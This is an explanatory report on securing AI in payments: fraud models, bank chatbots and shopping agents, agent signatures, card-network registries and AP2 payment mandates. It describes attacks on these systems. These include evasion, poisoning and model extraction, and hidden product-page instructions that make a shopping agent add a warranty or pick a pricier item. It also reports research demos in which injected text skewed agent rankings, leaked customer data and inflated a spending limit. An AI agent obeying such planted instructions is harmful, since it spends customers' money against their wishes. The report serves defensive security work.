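# Security controls for AI in payments, fraud detection and financial chatbots

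## The three kinds of system and the attacks on them

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks and payment firms use it in many ways, three of which directly involve payments. A fraud model scores each transaction by how likely it is to be fraudulent. A chatbot answers customers' questions in ordinary language. An agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan steps and take actions through tools, can search shops and pay on a person's behalf. Criminals have good reason to manipulate all three. A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harmful event. To choose controls well, a firm has to know what each system reads and what it can change.

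### One card purchase

Suppose a customer, Ruth, finds a £140 charge on her credit card from an online shop that sells coffee grinders. A shopping agent on her phone may have placed the order. Her bank's fraud model scored the purchase when it came in, and the bank's chatbot answers when she asks what the charge is.

A card payment has five parties. Ruth is the customer and the shop is the merchant. The merchant's bank is the acquirer, and Ruth's bank, which gave her the card, is the issuer. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules they both follow. At checkout the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that Ruth has enough credit and that the fraud score is acceptable, then sends its approval or refusal back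 by the same route. This takes seconds. The money moves later, from issuer to acquirer to merchant, less fees. If Ruth disputes the charge, the issuer can try to recover the money through the same chain, which is called a chargeback.

None of these parties sees everything. The merchant knows which items were in the order but not what else Ruth buys, while the issuer knows her spending but usually not the items. When an agent places the order, both may be unaware that a person didn't place it.

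The issuer's fraud model takes in a row of numbers and categories: the amount, the time, the merchant's trade and country, perhaps some details of the device, and how all of this compares with Ruth's past spending. It outputs a score, and the bank sets the threshold above which it refuses a purchase, asks Ruth to confirm it or sends it to an analyst. The model can therefore only let a payment through or delay or block it, and cannot move money itself. It can make a mistake by passing a thief's purchase or by blocking Ruth's.

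Some banks now use an AI agent alongside the fraud model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes one example in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large international bank, whose systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day, built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from other changes that year. The analysts' approval matters for security as well as quality, because fraudsters produce the patterns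 the agent studies and so have some influence over its input.

A bank chatbot takes in the customer's words, the bank's standing instructions to the language model, and any account records and help pages the bank's software fetches. If it can only produce text, the worst outcomes are a false statement and a leak of someone's data. Many banks want chatbots to do more, and the Financial Stability Board lists payments and loan requests among the tasks they can handle. A chatbot that can freeze a customer's card or start a transfer is an agent and needs an agent's controls.

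The shopping agent takes Ruth's request, such as a grinder for under £150, and then reads product pages, reviews and perhaps her email, most of which strangers wrote. It picks a product and a seller, and it can spend her money. It may come from a technology company with no tie to her bank or the shop. GoCardless (2026), a bank-payments firm, says it took the UK's first agentic account-to-account payment in September 2026, a recurring donation to the charity Trussell. Such a payment moves between bank accounts without using the card network, so the controls that protect Ruth's card purchase do not automatically cover it.

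### How common these systems are

The most useful official figures are British. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth such survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's news article *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Some of that rise may come from a change in who answered. Legal 500's briefing *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and questions changed between editions, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Large firms also dominate the count of systems, with ten respondents running 43% of them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026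 Survey* (2026).

The detailed findings on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Four in five had deployed agents, mostly to advise a person who then decides. About 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, reported broad autonomy. DIGIT reports 16% for automated customer communications, or 34% including deployments planned for the coming year. For sensitive actions such as starting payments, the figure was at most 9%, even including planned deployments.

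The survey counts only agents that financial firms run themselves, so it leaves out customers' agents such as Ruth's shopping agent. A bank that has deployed no agents can still receive payments started by a customer's agent. There is less evidence about how widely customers use them. In a YouGov poll of 2,184 UK adults, commissioned by GoCardless in November 2026, 13% said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next twelve months, and 7% had bought something in the past three months because an AI assistant recommended it. GoCardless sells an agentic checkout and presumably would have preferred a higher number, which makes the low one a little easier to believe, though people are poor at predicting what they will do.

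*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is the better source for fraud models and customer service. Its respondents included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions. Among these firms, 74% used AI in customer support, 57% used it in fraud detection, and 52% had adopted agentic AI in some form. All three figures include pilots, which account for 29 of the 52 percentage points for agentic AI. "Customer support" is also broader than chatbots, since it could include tools that help human staff. Live use of each system is therefore lower than these figures, but the survey's summary lacks the detail needed to estimate precisely how much lower.

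### Attacks on the models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive AI, which includes fraud models, from generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, what the attacker wants to damage (the system's availability, the integrity of its outputs or the privacy of the data it holds), and how much the attacker knows and controls.

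*Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A thief who has Ruth's card number and some idea of her habits might keep each purchase close to what she normally buys, so that its score stays under the bank's threshold. Much of the research on evasion concerns images, where a change too small for a person to see can change the model's answer. Transactions are harder to alter this way, because the altered purchase must still be one that the payment network will process and the thief wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty with network traffic, where methods borrowed from images tend to produce inputs that could not exist.

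Real attackers often use simple tricks instead of mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones that attackers had made with techniques such as cropping and blurring. A case closer to payments involves ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify benefit claimants. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes. That number includes only the attempts the company noticed and doesn't measure how many succeeded. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later fooled the checks by wearing various wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

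*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts training data or labels so that the model learns something false. Fraud models learn from past purchases that the bank has labelled honest or fraudulent, and those labels depend heavily on customers' complaints. If the grinder shop were a front, its owners could spend months buying from it with their own cards. Nobody would complain, the bank would label the purchases honest, and the next version of the model would learn that the shop is safe. This is close to what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels. A customer who falsely reports an honest purchase as fraud corrupts the label itself.

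A supplier, or an attacker who has broken into its systems, can also tamper with a model before the bank receives it. Banks are poorly placed to notice the tampering. In the UK survey, 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material came from third parties. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for in-house systems, but only 24% did so for systems they bought.

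In *model extraction*, the attacker queries a working model repeatedly to learn how it behaves. Every card purchase is such a query, since the buyer learns whether the issuer approved it. With enough answers, a gang could train a substitute for the issuer's fraud model and practise evading it without alerting the issuer. Researchers have similarly trained a "shadow" model of the security company Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it against the real one. Card approvals should be harder to learn from, because a refusal may only mean that the customer has run out of credit. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy attack, using "privacy" in the field's broader sense, which covers confidential information about a model as well as about people.

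Language models have a weakness of their own called *prompt injection*, in which an attacker uses text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the bank's instructions, the customer's question and any document the software fetches all reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which instructions the model should follow. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. For example, someone opens a chat with Ruth's bank, types a message that poses as an order from the bank's staff, and gets the chatbot to promise a refund that the bank's policy forbids.

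The indirect form arrives in a page, message or document that the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. The grinder shop might hide an instruction on its product page for any visiting agent to add a £30 warranty. Ruth's agent would read it and add the warranty without her ever seeing the instruction. The chatbot is exposed in a less obvious way. Merchants supply part of the description that appears on a card statement, so if the chatbot fetches that description to answer Ruth's question, the bank's model reads text that a merchant wrote.

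### Why ordinary security does not stop them

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the messages between merchant and issuer. Access control limits who can open a file or log in to a system, and patching removes known flaws in software. AI-specific measures would achieve little without these controls, because an intruder who can rewrite the bank's transaction records does not need to fool the fraud model. Wavestone, a consultancy, claims in an article for the trade body UK Finance that 70% of AI security controls come from traditional cybersecurity. The figure draws on Wavestone's own benchmark and client work, so it is a rough guide at best.

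Ordinary security also makes attacks on the model harder. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's design and training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the model and can only send inputs and see the outputs. A bank that restricts access to its model files and training data limits attackers to black-box attacks.

These attacks can still work. A black-box attack uses "system interfaces readily available for normal use", in NIST's phrase, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That number comes from research on classifiers in general, and a thief who tried 1,000 purchases on one card would be stopped early. But each attempt is valid input. The thief's purchase comes from a real merchant through a real acquirer in the correct format, and encryption protects it exactly as it protects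 Ruth's. The page with the hidden line reaches her agent over a secure connection from the shop that owns the address.

There is also no flaw to patch in the usual sense, because the program runs as its engineers wrote it and the fault lies in what the model learned. Retraining may help, but widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal proofs of security, under stated conditions, that much of modern cryptography has. Defences stay in use because they appear to work, until somebody breaks them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one research team that got past 13 published defences against evasion.

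### Identity, permission and the timing of controls

Authentication and authorisation are often treated as one check, but they are separate when software does the shopping. Authentication checks who or what is making a request, and authorisation checks that the requester is allowed to do what it asks. (Card firms also use "authorisation" for the issuer's decision to accept or decline a payment; calling that decision "approval" avoids confusion.) When Ruth's agent reaches the checkout, a signed request can show the shop which agent it is, but not whether Ruth allowed it to spend £140 on a grinder. The evidence for that is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy or pay.

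An agent that has read the shop's hidden line still passes authentication, because it is still Ruth's agent. Authorisation may stop the purchase, depending on how her permission is worded. If it says "buy a grinder", the warranty may be accepted as part of the order. If it sets a limit of £150, the new total of £170 exceeds it and the payment fails, even though nobody has detected the injection.

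That limit is a preventive control because it stops harm before it happens. A detective control reveals past or ongoing problems, as when the bank alerts Ruth to a payment at a shop she has never used. A corrective control limits or undoes the damage, as when the bank freezes the card, starts a chargeback, or replaces a poisoned fraud model with an earlier version. UK firms seem to have stronger controls before deployment than after it. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval and pre-deployment review were widespread, while DIGIT reports ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic review at around half of firms each. Poisoning and extraction can take weeks or months, so ongoing monitoring gives a firm its best chance of catching them.

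One tool can serve as more than one kind of control. A fraud model's score is used both to detect a suspicious purchase and to prevent the loss by refusing it, so a thief who evades the model defeats detection and prevention together. Ruth can then recover the money only through a chargeback, which depends on her reading her statement.

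## How a merchant or bank verifies an automated agent

When Ruth's shopping agent opens the grinder shop's website, the shop has to decide whether to serve it. Many shops try to block automated visitors because criminals use them to test stolen card numbers and rivals use them to copy prices. These defences may well block Ruth's agent too, since it also moves through pages faster than a person. Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes the same problem at the payment stage, where agents' purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. Visa has reason to stress the problem because it sells a remedy, but the problem is real. The shop needs to recognise the agents it is willing to serve by something an impostor cannot copy.

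### Names, addresses and passwords

Every web request can carry a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it. Any program can send any name, so the string doesn't prove identity. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, an agent that works through an ordinary browser may also have to send the browser's name so that pages display properly, which leaves it no clear way to send its own.

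The shop could instead check the IP address, the number that identifies the connection a request comes from. *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen's post for the website delivery and security company Cloudflare, warns that attackers can fake this too. Even a genuine address may not show which company runs the agent, because many agent companies rent servers whose addresses belong to a cloud provider and can pass from one customer to another. An agent company could buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its last owner.

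A password shared between the agent and each shop would be harder to fake, but the agent's provider would need an arrangement with every shop on the internet, and any shop could leak the password.

### Signing a request

A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead of a shared secret. The agent's provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The agent's software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a shop can verify signatures without being able to forge them.

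*HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, sets out a standard way to sign web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in February 2024 as RFC 9421. An encrypted connection protects a message only between two machines, and a request may pass through several gateways that decrypt it and send it on over a new connection. A signature stays with the request the whole way. Gateways also reorder and reformat requests for legitimate reasons, which would break a signature over the raw text. The signer therefore chooses which parts to cover, and the signer and the verifier both write those parts out in the same fixed form.

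Suppose Ruth's agent comes from a company at agent.example and orders the grinder from grinders.example. With the long values shortened, its request might look like this:

```
POST /checkout
Host: grinders.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:hT4...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000060;
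    keyid="pX9..."; nonce="c7R..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zk2...:

1 coffee grinder, total GBP 140, deliver to Ruth
```

The last line is the order. The content digest is a short fingerprint of the order, and it changes if the order changes. The signature input lists the parts the signature covers: the method (here POST, which submits something), the shop's host name, the path, the digest, and the address where the agent's provider publishes its keys. It also gives the creation and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970, here one minute apart. The key identifier identifies the public key, the nonce is a random value used only for this signature, and the tag shows which protocol the signature belongs to.

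From these parts the agent writes out a text known as the signature base:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": grinders.example
"@path": /checkout
"content-digest": sha-256=:hT4...:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": (the list of covered parts, with the
    times, key identifier, nonce and tag)
```

The agent signs this text and adds the result to the request. The shop confirms that the signature covers every part the shop requires and that the current time falls between the signature's creation and expiry. It looks up the public key, rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, and checks the signature against it. It also computes its own hash of the order and compares it with the digest.

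If an attacker controls a gateway between the agent and the shop and changes the delivery address, the order no longer matches its digest. If the attacker also replaces the digest, the signature base changes and the signature check fails. The shop has to make both checks. Backman and colleagues warn that a shop that checks only the signature will accept an altered order sent with the original digest.

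If the attacker instead sends an exact copy of the request an hour later, the shop rejects it because it has expired. The attacker cannot extend the expiry time, because it is part of the signed text. A different shop would also reject the copy, because the host name would not match.

An exact copy sent to the same shop within the minute passes all of these checks, and the shop can detect it only by its nonce. The shop keeps a record of the nonces it has seen and refuses any request that repeats one. It can delete each nonce once its signature expires, so the record stays small. If the shop runs several servers, they need to share the record and to check and update it in a single step. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both get through, and Ruth would buy two grinders.

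A shop can also switch verification off by accident, perhaps while fixing a fault, and see no change in its normal traffic, because genuine requests succeed whether or not the shop checks their signatures. Backman and colleagues therefore advise testing with invalid signatures as well as valid ones.

### Finding the right key

RFC 9421 lets its users decide which parts of a message a signer must cover and how a verifier finds the key. Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, specifies both for automated visitors. When the shop first sees agent.example, it fetches a list of public keys from a fixed location on that site, picks the one that matches the key identifier, and stores the list for later requests. The sender chose the address, so it is unverified until the fetch succeeds.

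The shop must store each key together with the address that published it. If the shop files keys under the key identifier alone, an impostor could publish a key on its own site, then sign a request with that key while giving agent.example as its address. The shop would attribute the request to Ruth's provider, which could not notice because the shop never contacts its site. Fetching a key is also risky because a stranger picks the address. Meunier and Major advise shops to limit the size of the reply and the time they wait for it, and to refuse addresses inside private networks.

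If the shop cannot reach the key list, it knows nothing about the sender. Meunier and Major call this result "unverified" and keep it separate from an invalid signature. They treat unsigned requests the same way, since these make up most web traffic and include nearly every human visitor.

The draft's minimum requirements are weaker than the grinder example. It requires neither a nonce nor a digest, and a signature can comply while covering only the shop's host name and the agent's key address. Anyone who saw such a request could attach its signature to a different order at the same shop until the signature expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no order to protect. A shop that takes payments from agents should require more, and the protocol lets it refuse a request and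 ask for a new signature with a nonce that the shop chooses.

### Visa's and Mastercard's registries

Anyone, including a criminal, can publish a key under Web Bot Auth. The protocol helps a shop recognise a visitor it has dealt with before but gives it no reason to trust a new one. Lohe and Allen explain that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay also require an agent to register with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory it hosts. Agents join Visa's scheme through Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company's programme for shopping by agents, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions.

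VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of information that a Visa-approved agent can send a shop. *Agent intent* shows that the agent is on Visa's register and whether it is there to look up product details or to buy. *Consumer recognition* shows whether the customer has an account with the shop or, as Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* adds, has dealt with it before. *Payment information* is optional and carries payment data in a form that suits the shop's checkout, such as a network token, which stands in for the card number. If Ruth had bought coffee from the grinder shop last year, consumer recognition would let the shop treat her as a returning customer even though it never sees her browser.

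Both networks go beyond the Web Bot Auth minimum by requiring a nonce and using the tag to distinguish browsing from paying. Merchants can have Cloudflare verify requests. It gets the key from the network's directory and checks the times, nonce, tag and signature. Lohe and Allen give a sample browsing request whose signature covers the host name and path and is valid for an hour. That is reasonable for a catalogue page, but the signature on a checkout request should also cover the order.

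The details are not yet settled. The sample has the tag "web-bot-auth", but the checks in the same post look for "agent-browser-auth" for browsing and "agent-payer-auth" for paying. The September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth requires "web-bot-auth" and a key address, which the sample lacks. Two verifiers that follow different versions could therefore reach different results for the same request, so a merchant needs to know which version its provider uses.

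The signed request goes no further than the shop or its website provider. Ruth's bank receives a card message instead, so it needs separate evidence. In Visa's European purchases, that evidence comes from a passkey, a signing key on the customer's device that she typically unlocks with her fingerprint, face or PIN. The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe* (2026) reports that every purchase in the programme used a passkey, linking the payment to a verified user and her instruction. Visa says this helps issuers meet the EU's rules on strong customer authentication. If an agent contacts a bank directly, the bank could verify the agent's signature as a shop does.

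### Withdrawing a key

Providers routinely replace their keys. Under Web Bot Auth, a provider publishes the new key at the same address as the old one, so shops still recognise the agent when the old key is later removed.

A stolen key is a more serious problem, because the thief can sign anything with it. The provider can delete the key from its list at once, but a shop will accept the key until its stored copy of the list expires. In Meunier and Major's sample list, that takes a day. They define no way to warn shops sooner and say that deletion is not revocation. They consider short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. These limit how long a copied signature works, but a thief who has the key can keep signing new requests.

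If the provider's key list goes offline, shops are meant to keep using their stored copy. Otherwise, a brief outage would make every shop stop recognising the provider's agents. However, if a key is stolen around the time of an outage, it stays usable for longer.

Because Visa and Mastercard run their own directories, either can presumably remove an agent entirely, not just replace its key. Stored copies of keys could delay the removal too. Cloudflare keeps the keys it has fetched, and Lohe and Allen do not say how often it refreshes them. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant validates a signature but not how Visa withdraws an agent. Before relying on either directory, a merchant should ask how long a removed key would keep working, then check the answer by having a test key removed.

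### Use and standards so far

Visa has moved from trials to live agent purchases. More than 30 European card issuers have supported them, as have merchants such as lastminute.com and Frasers. Issuers that have completed purchases include Barclays, ING and Revolut. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that more than 175 issuers in 45 markets are now testing agent purchases with their own cards, and that over 140 participants have joined a new phase for merchants and payment firms. Because these figures count companies rather than agent purchases or the fraud that signatures have stopped, they are evidence of little beyond the industry's interest.

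Merchants also face several competing protocols. *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for AI payments* (The Paypers) describes a Visa gateway, then in pilot, that accepts payments started through four of them. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports joint work by the three firms in September 2026 to address the overlap.

An IETF working group adopted Web Bot Auth on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Web Bot Auth is still a draft that the group may change or replace, but it builds on RFC 9421, which has passed public review and has the IETF's approval. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an agent's provider states who it is, what the agent is for, how often it expects to send requests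 and which keys it uses. The provider writes this card itself, so a shop should not treat it as proof of approval.

Other standards bodies are involved less directly. EMVCo maintains technical specifications for card payments, and the OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard. When Visa announced its protocol, it said it was committed to aligning with both, but that commitment has not yet produced a shared standard. The FIDO Alliance helps maintain the standards behind passkeys, so its work affects how issuers check the customer.

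### A bank's own agents

A bank also has to verify agents that it runs itself, such as the one that proposes fraud rules for analysts to approve. The bank controls both the agent and the systems the agent calls, so it doesn't need a public directory or card network to confirm the agent's identity. It can issue that identity itself and decide how long it lasts.

Internal software often logs in with a password or key that stays the same for years, and anyone who copies it can use it until somebody notices. A short-lived credential gives a thief much less time. The bank's identity system confirms that the agent is running where it should, then issues a token that identifies the agent and expires after perhaps an hour. To revoke the agent's access, the bank stops renewing the token, and access ends within the hour even on systems that didn't receive a revocation notice.

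Sheffer (2026) announced a revised IETF draft under which internal programs sign their HTTP requests and present a Workload Identity Token, which links a program's name to its public key. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the matching private key. The signature also protects requests when proxies inside the bank decrypt the traffic. A separate proposal (IETF, 2026) would similarly bind keys to the access tokens of OAuth, a common system for granting software access to accounts and data.

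Each agent needs its own identity. If the fraud-rule agent and the customer chatbot shared one, the bank could not tell from its logs which one had opened a customer's records, and could not cut off one without cutting off the other. Meunier and Major give the same advice about signing keys.

Each agent also needs a named owner, because a credential identifies only the software and a person has to answer for what it does. The owner is an employee who can explain the agent's purpose, decides whether it still needs its access, and is the person to call when something goes wrong. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the bank should let the credential expire. The bank has no such control over Ruth's shopping agent. It cannot inspect the machine the agent runs on or decide how long its keys stay valid. If there is a problem, the bank can only refuse the agent's requests and complain to the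 provider or the card network.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Visa goes further in its guide for developers, claiming that validating the signature ensures that the request, "and thus the agent", is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The check supports this claim only for the request, not for the agent.

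Ruth's agent follows the shop's hidden warranty line, then takes the fingerprint of the £170 order and signs it. Every check passes because nobody changed the order after the agent signed it. The checks would also pass if the agent had misread Ruth's request and ordered the wrong grinder.

A signature may also identify less than a shop expects, because under Web Bot Auth the key belongs to the agent's provider. Meunier and Major discourage keys tied to one person, since shops could use them to track people, so one key may cover all of a provider's customers. If hidden instructions hijack a hundred of the provider's agents, the shop sees them under the same address as all the others, and blocking that address would also turn Ruth away.

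Extra signatures on a request do not prove who is acting for whom. An agent may work through a browser that another company hosts, and both may sign the request. The browser's signature can show that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent gave the browser permission to act.

These limits matter when a shop decides which other checks a signed agent can skip. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot protection and firewall rules. Shops would lose fewer genuine sales, but a hijacked agent would get through too. It would be safer to exempt registered agents only from tests of whether a visitor is human, which they are bound to fail, and to keep the limits on request rates and the filters for malicious input. The shop still needs Ruth's mandate, whichever checks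 it keeps.

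## How a customer's permission to pay is recorded and checked

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for mandates. It covers the messages between the customer, the agent, the shop, the customer's wallet and the shop's payment processor, but does not change the card networks' own systems. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups will continue developing it.

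In one of AP2's examples, an agent buys a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. Suppose Ruth similarly asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $100 from an American online shop.

### The three original mandates

Version 0.1 of AP2 divides Ruth's permission into three signed records.

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it fixes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Ruth, if the agent will buy in her absence | The agent's description of her request, the payment methods it may charge and an expiry time | The shop decides whether it can meet the request |
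| Cart | The shop, then Ruth | The exact shoes, total price, delivery address and payment method | The shop commits to the sale and keeps proof that Ruth agreed |
| Payment | Ruth, on her own device | The amount, the payment method and whether she was present | The card network and issuer learn that an agent took part and can judge the risk |

The intent mandate holds Ruth's request in ordinary language, as the agent understood it. Ruth can read this easily, but a shop's software cannot easily check an order against it, because somebody has to judge whether a trail shoe counts as a running shoe. A shop that is unsure can insist that Ruth come back and choose. Version 0.1 described purchases made in the customer's absence but left full support for them to a later release.

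AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* merges the intent and cart mandates into a *checkout mandate*, which covers the goods, and keeps a separate payment mandate. Each can be *open*, setting conditions such as a maximum price, or *closed*, approving one finished order. The conditions follow a fixed format, so a program can check an order against them without interpreting Ruth's wording. Version 0.2 also gives the agent its own signing key for purchases made when she is absent, and adds defences against reusing old mandates.

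### When the customer confirms the order

If Ruth is present, her agent finds a pair at $95 and asks the shop for a checkout, which is the shop's signed record of the order. The agent asks Ruth's wallet which payment methods she has and picks one. It then sends the order to a *trusted surface*, a screen that shows Ruth exactly what she is about to approve. AP2 forbids using a language model there, because a manipulated model could misdescribe the order. Once Ruth approves, the trusted surface obtains signatures on the two closed mandates.

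Both mandates contain the same fingerprint of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can attach Ruth's payment permission for the shoes to a different order. The fingerprint also lets the wallet handle the payment without seeing the shopping list. AP2 requires a signature method with a random element, which makes the fingerprint unpredictable and stops anyone from guessing the list by fingerprinting likely orders.

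The wallet then verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment credential. The shop verifies the checkout mandate and confirms that its fingerprint matches the checkout the shop signed. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential covers this checkout. All three must run these checks in ordinary, predictable code, even if they use language models elsewhere. The shop and the processor each return a receipt, whether they accept or refuse.

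Under AP2, either Ruth or an agent provider on the verifier's list of trusted companies can sign a closed mandate. If the provider signs, the shop relies on the provider's assurance that Ruth approved.

### When the agent buys alone

If Ruth wants the agent to wait for a lower price, she approves open mandates on the trusted surface before she leaves. According to Eco, a payments company, the checkout conditions in these mandates can cover permitted shops and items, while the payment conditions can cover a budget, permitted payees and payment methods, an amount range, dates and rules for repeat purchases. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the job.

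When the price drops, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop, and the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The shop checks the goods against Ruth's conditions and the wallet checks the money, so Ruth needs both checks. If the shoes cost $105, the wallet refuses the payment.

An agent could still try to use one permission twice. AP2's *Flow Examples* forbid an agent from creating overlapping mandates until it learns that the earlier attempt failed. However, this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A wallet should therefore keep its own record of used mandates and refuse repeats.

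### What the signatures leave out

These signatures protect the order once the shop and the customer or agent have signed it. By then the agent has already chosen the shoes, and the mandates don't record how it chose them.

Suppose the shop sells two suitable pairs, one at $70 and one at $95. The description of the $95 pair falsely states that the $70 pair is discontinued and that the $95 pair replaces it. Ruth's agent relies on this description and orders the $95 pair. The shop signs an accurate checkout, the price is under $100, and every check passes. Ruth has spent $25 more than she needed to. Even if she approves the order in person, the trusted surface shows her the $95 pair and its correct price, but not the $70 pair.

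AP2's designers anticipated this general kind of manipulation. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes the protocol's security guidance, which calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the mandates' conditions to limit the harm. Ruth's $100 limit caps her loss but cannot recover the $25.

### What three studies found

In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Gupta reported an attack on a shopping system they had built to the version 0.1 design. The system had four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its only task was to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten normal runs, no irrelevant product came first. When the researchers hid instructions in a product's description, that product came first in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences. In the other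 four, the product partly fitted the request, so the instructions' influence is harder to establish.

Debi and colleagues also posed as a dishonest user and asked for other customers' data, which the system disclosed in two of ten runs. Ten runs are enough to show that an attack is possible, but too few to estimate precisely how often it works. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 6% to 51%. The product test measured rankings, not completed purchases.

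Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, published a broader analysis of version 0.2 in August. They considered five deployment architectures:

- one agent for the shopper and one for the merchant;
- the same pair, each with its own server of software tools;
- a team of agents on each side;
- a marketplace that fronts for many sellers;
- a single tool server that both sides share.

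They catalogued 48 threats across these architectures and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of them. Each rating is the average of a standard severity score and a score for agent features such as autonomy and tool use. Eight independent raters reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement is good evidence that people can apply the scale consistently, but it isn't evidence that the attacks are likely.

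Five demonstrations cover all eight high-risk threats. In the one closest to Ruth's purchase, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. One agent in the shopper's team checks the proposed permission against the request, but a software release has loosened its instructions. According to the seller's catalogue, the order may need authorisation for up to $80, and the seller's quote tool returns that range without naming a payee. The checking agent accepts the catalogue's claim and the quote. The user sees the $80 described as headroom and approves it, and the seller then charges $80 for the camera. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code reject any limit above the user's, and that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and point out a missing payee.

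The other demonstrations rely on faults in the systems around the mandates:

- A competitor on a shared tool server registers a tool under a name close to the real one. It collects transaction details from misdirected requests and uses them to call functions reserved for the wallet. Tying each tool name to one server, and making callers sign their requests, prevents this.
- A wallet company stores several merchants' payment tokens together without recording which merchant owns each, and one merchant retrieves a rival's. The company needs to label every token and check the label.
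- An attacker changes one character in the address that identifies the protocol version. The agent accepts the lookalike and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protection against reuse. The agent should require an exact match.
- A thief with a stolen card runs his own agent and writes a low risk score, and a false record of a completed identity check, into an unsigned field. The wallet and processor trust the field and skip the one-time code. They should accept only signed risk data from an approved source.

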